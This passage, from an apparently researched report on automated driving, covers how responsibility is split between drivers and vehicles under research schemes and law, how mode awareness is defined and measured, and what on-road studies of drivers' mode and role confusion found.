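The scheme uses the vocabulary of role-based design, but its method is leftover allocation described from the driver's point of view. Brouwer himself uses the word "leftovers". He starts from the rule that a person must do every part of driving that is not automated and compensate for every part that is not perfectly automated. This makes the scheme useful for auditing a car, because a designer could list the manoeuvres and find that one function leaves the driver supervising in one lane and performing at the next exit. It is much less useful for choosing a role, and 15 roles are too many to teach to car buyers.

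### Roles written into law

Legal roles, unlike the researchers' roles, determine who can be prosecuted. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge". This is a person in a vehicle with an authorised self-driving feature switched on, who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it.

The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The law otherwise treats her as the vehicle's driver, so she keeps other duties. For instance, she commits an offence if she switches the feature on when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle is in a dangerous state. She also loses her protection if she deliberately tampers with the equipment to use the feature where it is not authorised.

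Her most important duty begins when the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a take-over request. The protection lasts through a transition period, then ends whether or not she has taken over, unless the offence results from certain breaches by the car of its authorisation requirements. A driver who relies on the protection must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, so a reliable record of the active mode is useful to her as well as to the police.

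None of this appears to be in force yet. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from 28 July, reports that permits for automated passenger services began in May but that much of the wider framework still depends on secondary legislation. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the target for implementing the Act.

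The United Nations framework includes a role called the "fallback user". The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts for two groups of countries, and neither yet binds manufacturers directly. The first, draft Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, according to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The second, a global technical regulation, has no direct legal effect until countries write it into their own law, according to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*.

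The fallback user is a person inside the vehicle who must take over driving when the system's fallback calls for it. She must be correctly seated, able to drive and in contact with the steering control before the system finishes switching off. The last condition also places a requirement on the car, which must have some means of detecting her hands.

The framework also divides automated features into those that rely on a fallback user, called ADSF-1, and those that do not, called ADSF-2. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal, SAE held that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their operational design domain. The details are still changing. On 1 October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for a clarification about passengers who want to drive, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks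 vehicle regulations. Under their proposal, an ADSF-2 system would begin handing over control only if it could determine that the passenger was available to become the driver.

These rules do not cover hands-free Level 2 functions. A separate regulation covers them as driver control assistance systems, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) lists that regulation as in force.

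Some laws divide the duties at Level 3 in other ways. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, Switzerland still calls the person a driver, but on the motorway she need not watch the road continuously and must only be ready to resume driving. France also keeps the driver but relieves her of specified responsibility for what the system does. In Texas, the system is the legal operator while it is on, but the vehicle's owner generally receives the traffic ticket, so a commuter who owns her car could be fined for an offence even though she was not the operator.

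### One car under every scheme

If the commuter's Level 2 mode is a hands-free one, the schemes classify her car's two automated modes as follows.

| Scheme | Hands-free Level 2 mode | Level 3 mode |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 | Driver | Fallback-ready user |
| AgeLab | Driving | Driving or riding, depending on the version of the test |
| Koopman's modes | Supervised | Supervised, or automated if the car can reach safety without her |
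| Koopman's six roles | Supervisor | Standby, then operator |
| Brouwer | Supervising the steering and speed, performing any manoeuvre the car cannot do | Available |
| UK Act | Driver | User-in-charge, if the feature is authorised |
| UN framework | Driver, under separate rules | Fallback user |

At Level 2, all the schemes require the commuter to watch the road and differ only in what they call her role. AgeLab and J3016 call her the driver, while Koopman considers that the vehicle drives and she is responsible for its safety. Only Brouwer's scheme makes her role depend on whether the car can also change lanes.

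The disagreement about Level 3 affects who is responsible for a crash. Suppose she is reading her messages in the jam, misses the take-over request, and the car hits the one in front a few seconds later. If the mode was "supervised" in Koopman's sense, she should have been watching all along and is responsible, unless no reasonable person could have intervened. If it was "automated", she is not responsible for the driving error. Under the British Act, her responsibility depends largely on whether the transition period had ended. She is protected if it was still running and probably exposed to liability if it was over. J3016 does not cover responsibility, because SAE International did not write it to assign blame.

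Much of the dispute is about what the car does when nobody responds. Under SAE's reading of the UN framework, a Level 3 car would then try to bring itself to a safe stop. If it can always do so, the case for calling its user a supervisor is weak. If it can't, safety depends partly on her attention, and telling her that she may look away is misleading.

### What changes when the role comes first

A role is possible only if the system can do everything that the role leaves out. If a manufacturer tells a commuter that she is a passenger, the car must handle the whole driving task and the fallback. If the car still depends on her for part of that work, nobody will be doing that part. Every role-based scheme must therefore take the system's capability as an input, because capability limits which roles are available.

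Let *T* be everything that driving on a given road requires, *S* the part the system performs reliably, and *H* the part given to the person. Every part of *T* must be in *S*, in *H* or in both. In leftover allocation, designers make *S* as large as possible and set *H* = *T* − *S*. In role-based design, they first look for an *H* that people can perform well, then check that *S* covers the rest.

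If the check fails, the designers have to improve the system, restrict the function or choose another role. They may also let *S* and *H* overlap, as when the driver keeps steering while the car also steers. Leftover allocation rules out such overlap by definition.

Putting the role first also changes which improvements are worth selling. Suppose engineers halve the number of mistakes that a Level 2 system makes. Under capability-based design, this is progress, but the commuter's role hasn't changed. She still has to watch the road for the remaining mistakes, and she now has less to keep her alert. A role-based designer might hold back some features and work instead on making the car able to stop safely on its own, since that could free her from watching. The drawback is that drivers may wait years for features that would have helped them in the meantime, some of which might have prevented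 crashes.

The new schemes differ from the old ones at the boundaries that matter most to the driver, though a sceptic could say they are mostly a relabelling. Koopman maps his assistive mode to Level 1 and part of Level 2, his supervised mode to Levels 2 and 3, and his other two modes to Levels 4 and 5. But unlike J3016, his scheme splits Level 2 according to whether the driver still exercises continuous control, and it separates Level 3 cars that depend on her from those that do not.

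### Whether people can perform a clear role

The instruction to watch the road at all times and intervene at once if the car makes a mistake is clear, but few people may be able to follow it for an hour. Brouwer warns that people cannot necessarily fill a role safely just because it exists, and his roles include no measure of how demanding they are. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, supports clear and harmonised legal roles but also warns against underestimating the demands on people who supervise.

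A clear role can even leave the person worse off if it serves mainly to assign blame. In his essay on human roles, Koopman argues that some arrangements make human mistakes inevitable and that holding the operator responsible for those mistakes is unjust. The British Act protects the user-in-charge during the transition period, but this helps only if the period is long enough for someone who has been reading to understand the surrounding traffic.

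Designers therefore have to test separately whether people know their role and whether they can perform it. The AgeLab survey addressed only whether people know their role, and only through survey questions. Among the schemes, Koopman's supervised mode comes closest to covering whether they can perform it, because it requires that an ordinary driver without special training can reasonably be expected to keep the car safe. He places the limit at intersections as a practical judgement, citing no experiment.

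## What mode awareness consists of and how it is measured

The commuter has to know that a role is currently hers before she can perform it. This knowledge is part of mode awareness, an idea researchers took largely from aviation.

### From the cockpit to the car

Programmers encountered mode confusion in the text editors of the 1980s, where a key could type a letter in one mode and carry out a command in another. In aircraft, the same kind of ambiguity could be fatal. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. According to Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, the crew confused two descent modes, probably because of a heavy workload. They intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute, but in the active mode the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute. It was night, the weather was poor and they could not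 see the ground.

Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that flexible automation makes more demands on its human supervisor. Each extra mode offers another way to do the job, but the supervisor has to know how it works, judge when to use it, and keep track of which mode is active and what the automation is doing.

Keeping track of modes is harder when they change automatically. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the function that limited the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling-off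 too. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet still climbing at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. The function had armed and then disarmed, and the only sign was that a label had vanished from one display window.

A text editor changes mode only when somebody presses a key, but this autopilot changed mode because of the aircraft's position. Cars can also change mode because of their surroundings. A lane-keeping function may switch off when the lane markings fade, and the commuter's Level 3 function ends when the traffic jam clears. Most car buyers get only a manual to prepare them for such changes, whereas pilots are trained for them.

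### What there is to know

*Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* (Kurpiers et al., 2020) treats knowledge of the active mode, its abilities and the driver's duties as separate parts of mode awareness. The commuter can be wrong about any one of them alone. She may think Level 3 is on when Level 2 is. She may know that Level 2 is on but expect it to brake for a stationary lorry that it cannot detect. Or she may know the mode and its limits but think that she only has to rest a hand on the wheel.

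The commuter learns these things at different times. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025), a paper from Germany's federal road research institute, gives the usual labels: Type 1 awareness is general knowledge of the modes and how they work, and Type 2 is knowing which one is active now. She can learn Type 1 from the manual and keep it for years, but her Type 2 awareness goes out of date at every handover.

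Researchers disagree on how much "mode awareness" covers. The literature review *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* defines it as the driver's awareness of the current automation mode. By that definition, a driver is fully aware if she can name the mode, even if she believes she may read while using Level 2 automation. The three-part definition is more useful for safety because it classifies her awareness as incomplete.

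Kurpiers and colleagues also separate mode awareness from situation awareness, which includes knowledge of the surroundings. If the commuter takes the wheel after the jam, knowing that she must now drive, but has not seen the motorcycle beside her, she has mode awareness but incomplete situation awareness. Mode awareness also doesn't require her to know how the sensors work, because her mental model, or internal picture of the system, only has to be right about what the system does.

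### Confusion, error and rule-breaking

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode is active. Suppose the commuter has switched from Level 3 to Level 2 but believes that Level 3 is still on. If she then reads her messages, she commits a mode error, an action that would suit another mode but not the active one. If she happens to be watching the road anyway, she is confused but makes no error, and nobody can tell from her behaviour that she is mistaken about the mode.

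A driver with role confusion may identify the mode correctly and still be wrong about her task. For example, she may know that Level 2 is on but look away because she thinks the car will always warn her in time. A larger "Level 2" on the display would not help her, because she has already read it correctly.

Some drivers know the mode and the rule and break the rule anyway. In Plum and Shi's example, a driver using a Level 2 system gets a text message from their spouse and answers it. The driver may believe the car is in an automated mode, or may have decided that the reply matters more. Researchers usually call it misuse when the driver breaks the rule deliberately. Kurpiers and colleagues list fatigue, boredom, tolerance of risk and, above all, excessive trust among its causes. A reliable system encourages that trust because drivers rarely experience the limits they know about in theory.

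Papers define mode confusion differently. Kurpiers and colleagues also count uncertainty about the right behaviour as mode confusion. According to Plum and Shi, Haghzare and colleagues (2022) reserve the term for drivers whose Type 1 awareness is accurate but whose Type 2 awareness is lacking. Two studies of the same drivers could therefore report different rates of mode confusion.

### The car and the driver's belief as two state machines

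Computer scientists have tried to define mode awareness precisely enough to calculate with. They use state machines, which are lists of states with rules for moving between them when an event occurs.

Rushby's method requires two descriptions, one of the system and one of a mental model that an operator might plausibly have. A program then runs both on every possible order of events and looks for a reachable combination of states in which they do not match. Programmers call this search model checking. It covers cases that a test pilot might never fly, but it represents the pilot as much simpler than a real one.

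For the altitude incident, Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its pitch mode, which had four possible values, and whether altitude capture was armed. The pilot's model had just one, whether the aircraft would stop at the chosen altitude. The two descriptions agree as long as this condition holds:

*pilot expects a stop* = (*capture is armed* or *pitch mode is "altitude capture"*)

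The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds. In the sequence it found, the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects a vertical speed. Rushby next tried a repair that Leveson and Palmer had proposed after examining the design by hand. The program found that this repair created a new disagreement, and removing all the disagreements took two more changes. Rushby did not claim that his simplified description matched the real autopilot, so the result shows what the method can find rather than what was wrong with that aircraft.

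Bredereke and Lankenau add the user's senses, since people compare their expectations with what they perceive and not with what the machine does. Let *P* be the safety-relevant behaviour of the system as the user perceives it, and *E* the behaviour she expects to perceive. There is no mode confusion if

traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*E*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*E*)

A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a trace paired with a set of events that may fail to follow it. The car must do nothing that the driver has ruled out, and it must not omit anything she is counting on. It need not do everything she considers possible, so her expectations can be less specific than its behaviour. For example, a driver who knows that a take-over request may come at any moment is not confused when one comes.

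Their definition yields four causes of confusion. The user may have learned something false about the system. She may have left something important to safety out of the simplified picture she uses while driving. She may miss an event because she could not perceive it or was distracted. Or she may have a correct picture of the system but forget which state it is in.

Confusion can also begin well before anybody notices it. Bredereke and Lankenau describe an abstract machine that receives the inputs *a, b, a, a* and produces the outputs *x, y, z, z*, while its user expects *x, y, z, x*. The user's mental model stops matching the machine at the second input, but the user is surprised only at the fourth. Likewise, if Level 2 and Level 3 steer and brake identically, a driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 sees nothing wrong until the car meets something it cannot handle.

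### A take-over that ends in the wrong belief

The commuter's trip illustrates the method. In her car, a take-over from Level 3 always leads to manual driving. Her mental model has the same modes as the car but differs in one rule. She thinks that when Level 3 ends, the car returns to the mode it was in before.

| Event | Car's mode | Mode she believes is active |
|---|---|---|
| She pulls out of her drive | Manual | Manual |
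| She switches on Level 2 on the motorway | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| She switches on Level 3 in the jam | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| The jam clears, the car issues a take-over request and she takes the wheel | Manual | Level 2 |

The last row is a reachable state in which the two machines differ. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because she is still holding the wheel and watching the road. If her Level 2 mode is hands-free, she then lets go of the wheel and rests her feet, but keeps watching the traffic as a supervisor should. The automation is not steering, however, and will not brake for the car ahead.

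Suppose she is travelling at 40 miles an hour, two seconds behind another car, when that car slows abruptly to 20. The gap is about 36 metres and shrinks by about 9 metres a second, so it closes in four seconds, or slightly longer because her car loses some speed with nobody on the accelerator. She sees the brake lights at once but waits for her car to respond, as it always has in Level 2, and the wait uses up the time she had for braking.

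Her false rule may have worked for months. Whenever she entered Level 3 from manual driving, "back to the previous mode" and "back to manual" led to the same mode. A test drive with only that sequence would not reveal the problem, but a search through all sequences would. Designers could then change the car's rule or make the switch to manual unmistakable.

A model checker can show that this state is reachable but not how often drivers reach it. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* adds probabilities. It treats the car's modes as the states of a random process, where *b*ᵢₖ is the probability that the driver believes mode *k* is active when the car is in mode *i*. For each mode *i*, these probabilities add up to 1. The framework also distinguishes two kinds of error. The commuter's mistake is a "miss", because she believes automation is on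 when it is off and so is under-prepared. In a "false alarm", she believes she has to act when the automation is already acting, which is usually safer.

Her belief depends on how the car came to be in manual, not just on its being in manual. The framework can handle this complication by splitting manual into two modes, "manual from the start" and "manual after Level 3". The paper does something similar for the Tesla Model S, where one pull of a lever starts adaptive cruise control and two quick pulls add automatic steering. If only one pull registers, the car controls its speed but does not steer, and the driver may believe it is doing both until the road bends. The paper offers these cases as illustrations and does not estimate their probabilities from data.

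All these models rely on an assumed driver. Bredereke and Lankenau concede that real mental models are hard to extract and change as people learn and forget. Rushby replies that designers need only a plausible model, perhaps one drawn from training materials, because they are looking for design faults, not describing a particular operator. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) models tired drivers using adaptive cruise control in a convoy, but it does not validate its driver model either. Its program searches only a set number of steps, so a result of "no error" holds only within that limit.

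Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers the mode. A light showed whether altitude capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before every action. Her belief could still become wrong, but it was always correct when she acted. This remedy suits drivers less well, because the main duty of a driver supervising the automation is to keep watching. A commuter who thinks she is off duty takes no action that would prompt her to check the display.

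### Asking the driver

Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so they have to infer it. Plum and Shi know of no standard way to do so. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* found 218 publications from 1988 to 2019 and kept the 23 that specifically evaluated mode awareness. Some of their methods collected data during the drive and others afterwards, but none captured awareness, confusion and error together. A newer review, Plum and Shi's *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* (2026), was still in progress in April 2026.

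Questionnaires are the easiest method. Kurpiers and colleagues advise against asking people to rate their own mode awareness, because a driver with a false belief cannot know that it is false. They prefer a knowledge test in which participants write down the two main features of each system, match statements about limits and duties to the right system, and answer questions about its symbols and buttons. This measures Type 1 awareness reasonably directly, but a perfect score does not show which mode the driver thought was active during the drive. Taking the test before a drive can also change the driver's awareness, because recalling the rules helps people remember them while driving. Interviews after the drive avoid this problem but depend on memory.

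Probe questions measure the belief while the driver holds it. In the freeze-probe technique, researchers pause the experiment and ask the driver which mode is active. They can then compare the answer with the car's actual mode at that moment, as the state-machine account requires. However, pausing makes the drive less realistic and is hardly possible on a public road. A question about the mode also misses role confusion unless researchers also ask a second question, such as "May you look away now?"

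Researchers can instead ask drivers to think aloud. This may reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to ask about, but the commentaries are hard to compare across drivers. Putting thoughts into words may also change them and interfere with the driving.

### Watching the driver

Gaze is an obvious thing to measure because Level 2 requires the driver to watch the road and Level 3 does not. Eye-tracking works throughout a drive without interrupting it. No fixed share of time spent looking at the road proves awareness, and people behave differently in a simulator, where they cannot get hurt, so Kurpiers and colleagues propose comparing gaze across a sequence of manual driving, Level 2, Level 3 and Level 2 again. If a driver watches the road less in the second Level 2 drive than in the first, she may have carried over habits from Level 3. She may also just be tired, so they recommend measuring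 sleepiness too. Gaze data are also limited because a person can look at a symbol without taking in what it means.

Engagement in other tasks is easier to record. In *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness*, Forster, Geisel and colleagues (2020) put 49 BMW employees in a moving simulator with a tablet on which they could pick out the largest circle in a pattern. The Level 2 and Level 3 functions steered and controlled speed identically. In the 20 seconds after switching from manual to Level 3, participants tapped the tablet an average of 0.39 times in the first block and 1.57 times in the fifth. After switching from manual to Level 2, they tapped it 0.06 and 0.47 times.

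The difference between levels is consistent with people knowing which mode was on. But tapping also increased in Level 2, where the driver is supposed to supervise. This could mean that awareness fell, that trust rose or that participants had learned how much they could safely do. These explanations are harder to separate because participants were allowed to use the tablet whenever the automation was active and they felt safe. The measure seems suited to comparing displays or groups of drivers, but much less suited to deciding whether a particular driver is confused.

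Hand position shows whether a driver is physically ready to steer, but little about why her hands are there. Cameras or steering-wheel sensors can record it cheaply. Kurpiers and colleagues note that someone may hold the wheel in Level 3 out of habit or for comfort. In Forster and colleagues' simulator, Level 2 drivers received a signal to hold the wheel after 15 seconds with their hands off it. A driver who responds to such a signal behaves correctly even if she has no idea which mode is on.

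Researchers can also stage an event, such as a Level 2 system that silently stops following the lane, and record how quickly the driver intervenes. This measure comes closest to what matters for safety, and it can reveal confusion that earlier measures missed. But reaction time also depends on skill, fatigue and where the driver was looking. In one sample that Kurpiers and colleagues discuss, only 16 per cent of participants intervened before the car left the track. They attribute this to insufficient monitoring caused by poor mode awareness, but caution that a bad take-over can have other causes. The caution is right, and it weakens their first explanation. Staging a failure on a public road would also be too dangerous, so researchers there must wait for the system to reach a limit on its own.

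Kurpiers and colleagues recommend combining knowledge tests before and after the drive, gaze measurement during it, and a silent failure at the end, followed by questions about trust and what the driver was thinking. They have not validated the combination, partly because there is no accepted measure to compare it with. They also treat correct behaviour as a component of mode awareness, so a driver who knowingly breaks the rule counts as less aware. Plum and Shi treat awareness as a mental state and behaviour as evidence of it, which leaves open whether a driver who misbehaved was confused.

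### Hands off the wheel in Level 2

Suppose a camera records a driver with her hands in her lap while Level 2 is on. In a car with a hands-free Level 2 function, she is doing nothing wrong. If her car requires hands on the wheel, there are at least four explanations:

- She believes that Level 3 is on, which is mode confusion.
- She knows that Level 2 is on but thinks it is hands-free, perhaps because her previous car's was. This is role confusion.
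- She knows the rule and ignores it because the car has always stayed in its lane.
- She meant to hold the wheel, let go to reach for a bottle of water and forgot to put her hands back.

Plum and Shi draw such explanations as a branching tree and suggest that each branch has its own probability. Some invented figures show why this matters. Let 5 per cent of drivers be confused about the mode, and let 90 per cent of those take their hands off. Among the other 95 per cent, let 20 per cent take their hands off for some other reason. The probability that a driver with her hands off is confused is then

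0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.19

About four in five drivers who let go of the wheel are not confused about the mode, even though nearly every confused driver lets go. Counting every driver who lets go as confused would give a mode confusion rate of 23.5 per cent when the true rate was 5 per cent.

Keeping hands on the wheel does not prove mode awareness either. Plum and Shi point out that a driver who misunderstands the system can still behave correctly by coincidence, or because the car's interface prompted her to.

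Asking drivers at the right moment which function is on and whether it allows them to let go of the wheel would separate most of these cases. If a driver has let go while using a Level 2 function that forbids it, answering "Level 3" shows that she is confused about the mode. Answering "Level 2, and yes" shows that she is confused about her role. If she answers "Level 2, and no", she knew the rule, and only a further question can show whether she broke it on purpose or forgot. Her answer to that question is weaker evidence, because a driver who broke the rule on purpose has a reason to say she forgot.

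## How drivers lose track of mode and role: evidence from driving studies

In September 2022, three drivers in a road study in Gothenburg had a problem similar to that of the commuter who took the wheel after a traffic jam and wrongly believed that Level 2 was on. They came out of a Level 3 mode on a highway unsure what their car was doing, and at least two of them had expected it to go back to Level 2. The study is one of the few done on the road with a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 modes.

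### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, report how 16 people drove a modified Volvo XC90 with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, reanalysed the same drives to find out why the drivers made mistakes.

Level 2 was Volvo's Pilot Assist, which kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Level 3 was a Wizard-of-Oz simulation in which one wizard drove from the back seat, a second controlled the display, and a researcher sat in the passenger seat. When Level 3 ended, the car always returned to manual driving.

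The drivers were 44 years old on average and commuted by car every day. All of them were used to adaptive cruise control, and none worked in the car industry. The researchers explained the modes roughly as a dealer would to a customer collecting a new car. Each person then drove for about 45 minutes at up to 80 kilometres an hour, thinking aloud, and gave an interview afterwards. Level 3 was available for about eight minutes in each direction, with four take-over requests each way. The researchers switched between two displays, A and B, halfway through the drive and varied the order between drivers.

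| What drivers did | Times | With display A | With display B | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 16 | 3 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a take-over | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

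The drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident had pressed the brake or held down the accelerator. They noticed only after a while and did not understand why it had switched off. "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to," one said.

In nine of the 11 hands-off cases in Level 2, the driver let go of the wheel completely. In the other two, the driver's hands hovered beside it, apparently to see whether the car would steer by itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that drivers who let go may have been confused about the mode or the instructions, testing the system, or carrying over a habit from Level 3 despite knowing the mode had changed.

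Three drivers did the reverse and held the wheel in Level 3, two of them the whole time it was on. One of the three said, "I am trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems." This is the safer mistake, and it may not be a mistake, since a driver who doesn't yet trust a prototype has a good reason to hold the wheel.

All three cases of confusion after a take-over followed the driver's first take-over request. The drivers understood that they had to take over, but did not know which mode they were in afterwards. Those who had been using Level 2 before Level 3 started thought Level 2 would resume, the same mistake the commuter made.

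### Four drivers or fifteen

Kim and colleagues write that four of the 16 drivers tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable, but their table of results lists 15. It is therefore unclear whether nearly all the drivers made this mistake or only a few.

The 19 attempts more likely came from four drivers than from 15. Kim and colleagues describe drivers who tried repeatedly because the car rejected their attempts without explanation, and 19 attempts average nearly five each for four drivers but barely more than one each for 15. *Mind Over Matter* also supports the lower number. Novakazi and colleagues class such attempts as errors of commission, meaning actions that were wrong for the situation or not required, and found such errors in only five drivers.

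The matter is not quite settled. Novakazi and colleagues left out actions that a driver's commentary showed to be deliberate experiments, so other drivers may have pressed the buttons just to see what would happen. The two numbers would also be consistent if 15 drivers tried and four of them tried twice, making 19 attempts, though Kim and colleagues do not report this. The figure of five also doesn't clearly match the discussion of commission errors in *Mind Over Matter*, which quotes eight different drivers.

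The counts for the two displays are also hard to reconcile. Kim and colleagues recorded 16 of the 19 attempts with display A and three with display B. *Mind Over Matter* reports 19 commission errors in total with display A and 18 with display B. If all 19 attempts are among them, drivers made three commission errors of other kinds with display A and 15 with display B, a reversal that neither paper mentions. The counts are better used to identify possible errors than to estimate how often they occur.

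### How much weight sixteen drivers can bear

Five of 16 drivers is 31 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 59 per cent. For the three of 16 who were confused after a take-over, the interval is about 4 to 46 per cent. Both intervals are calculated as if the 16 were a random sample of drivers, but a recruitment agency selected them to fit a profile.

The result also depends on what counts as confusion. Kim and colleagues use "mode confusion" broadly, to include uncertainty about one's own role, and they count every hands-off case in Level 2 and every hands-on case in Level 3. Only the three cases after a take-over clearly involve doubt about the active mode. *Mind Over Matter*, which also uses a broad definition, reports 25 cases among eight drivers. The share of drivers confused during the same drives can therefore be 19 per cent under a narrow definition or 50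 per cent under a broad one.

Each driver received eight take-over requests, so there were about 128 take-overs if every driver accepted every offer of Level 3. Drivers voiced confusion after three of them. The true number may be higher, because the researchers knew of this kind of confusion only from what drivers said, and a driver who was sure of the wrong mode would have had no reason to mention it.

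Short exposure could bias the results in either direction. Kim and colleagues expect accidental deactivations to become rarer with practice, and the confusion after take-overs had already disappeared by the second request. But trust also grows with practice, and a commuter who has used Level 3 every day for a year may let go of the wheel in Level 2 more readily than someone who has used it for 16 minutes. Kim and colleagues also cite studies in which drivers' use of such systems changed little after a short introduction, which is hard to reconcile with their expectation that errors will fade.

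The Wizard-of-Oz method itself caused at least one kind of error. For safety, participants could end Level 3 only by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel, not by steering or braking. In two cases, a driver responded to a take-over request by putting both hands on the wheel without pressing the buttons. Novakazi and colleagues count these as failures to respond and attribute them to a misunderstanding of what Level 3 is for. In a car where a firm grip on the wheel counted as a take-over, the drivers' response would have been correct.

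### Feeling responsible in San Francisco

An earlier Wizard-of-Oz trial paired Level 2 with Level 4, two modes that should be easier to tell apart because a person using Level 4 is a passenger. In June 2019, 20 drivers each spent about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco Bay in another modified Volvo XC90. They could use Level 2 at any time but Level 4 only in dense traffic. While Level 4 was on, the steering wheel locked and the central screen offered apps such as YouTube. When the traffic cleared, the driver had up to a minute to take over.

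*Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) and *Levels of what?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) both draw on the interviews from this trial. They report the same month, route, car and driver ages, and *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) lists only one San Francisco trial among the four studies it brings together. Neither paper can therefore independently confirm the other.

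For *Levels of what?*, the researchers asked drivers to describe the two systems in their own words. Nobody's description followed the SAE levels. The drivers talked about the context, the vehicle and themselves, and Novakazi and colleagues turn these into three questions that a driver asks:

- When can I use the system?
- What does the vehicle do?
- What do I do?

About half of the statements were about the driver. Drivers' answers to the third question were mostly right. They knew that Level 2 required their constant attention and that Level 4 left them free to read or watch a video.

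Drivers did worse on the other two questions. One reversed the contexts, thinking Level 2 was for congestion and Level 4 for cruising. Some believed Level 2 needed other cars in front and alongside, which was actually a condition for Level 4. Some wrongly thought the car could read traffic lights and signs in Level 4. Drivers named few limits of the Level 4 system and described it as watching over them.

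The drivers were also unsure who was in control in Level 2. Many felt they shared control with the car, and some felt they were competing with it. One said, "It's kind of ambiguous to me exactly how much responsibility it's going to take." J3016 clearly defines the person as the driver, who must supervise throughout. But the drivers judged the car's authority by what it did, and it was steering gently and braking by itself.

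In *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi and colleagues compared whether drivers felt responsible with whether they were. The driver was responsible in Level 2 and the vehicle in Level 4. Only two of the 20 drivers judged this correctly in both modes. Most felt responsible in both, and ten said they felt responsible even in Level 4 because they were sitting in the driver's seat.

The more dangerous mismatch occurs when drivers feel free of responsibility in Level 2. Good performance contributed to this, because some drivers concluded that a car that steered, accelerated and braked smoothly did not need them. An icon on the display reminded them to hold the wheel, which conflicted with that impression, and many drivers overlooked it until a warning sounded. This explanation is plausible, but few participants' answers support it. In the paper's table of reasons, one participant mentioned the system's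 very good performance, and one mentioned that it steered, accelerated and braked.

Novakazi and colleagues conclude that only 10 per cent of participants understood the modes and their own responsibility correctly. This is too harsh, because a driver may feel morally or legally answerable for a car that she owns and switched on, and still know that she may read in Level 4. *Levels of what?* reports that these same drivers understood their tasks, so most of the mismatch probably concerns blame rather than behaviour. Drivers' views about blame can differ widely from how they behave, as with one Gothenburg driver who let go of the wheel in Level 2 but told the interviewer, "Legally speaking, I'm fully responsible for everything I do in my car."

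In *Levels of what?*, Novakazi and colleagues predicted that drivers would be notably more confused by Level 2 and Level 3 together than by Level 2 and Level 4. The Gothenburg trial combined Level 2 and Level 3, but comparing it with the San Francisco study does not test the prediction, because the cars had different displays, the drivers had different experience, and the Gothenburg researchers counted actions while the San Francisco researchers analysed interviews.

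### One automated mode or two

Kim and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to having several modes in one vehicle. Their trial cannot show this, because nobody drove the same car without Level 3.

According to Kim and colleagues, Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) compared a stage that alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 with one that offered only Level 2. Alternating led to a loss of mode awareness and more mode errors. Novakazi cites a 2019 simulator study by Feldhütter's group in which confusion between two modes was a problem, especially at transitions.

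Some increase is to be expected simply because a third mode creates more possible errors. In a car with two modes, manual and Level 2, a driver can mistake manual for Level 2 or Level 2 for manual. With three modes there are six possible errors, and with *n* modes there are *n*(*n* − 1). One of the four new errors, mistaking Level 2 for Level 3, is also the one that tempts people to stop watching the road. The comparison therefore gives designers a reason to ask whether a third mode is worth adding, but it does not show that two modes are safe.

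Studies show that drivers can also be confused in cars that have only Level 2 automation. Banks and colleagues (2018) observed drivers using a Level 2 system on the road. Some failed to switch it on properly, and some did not understand that it was on even though the display showed it.

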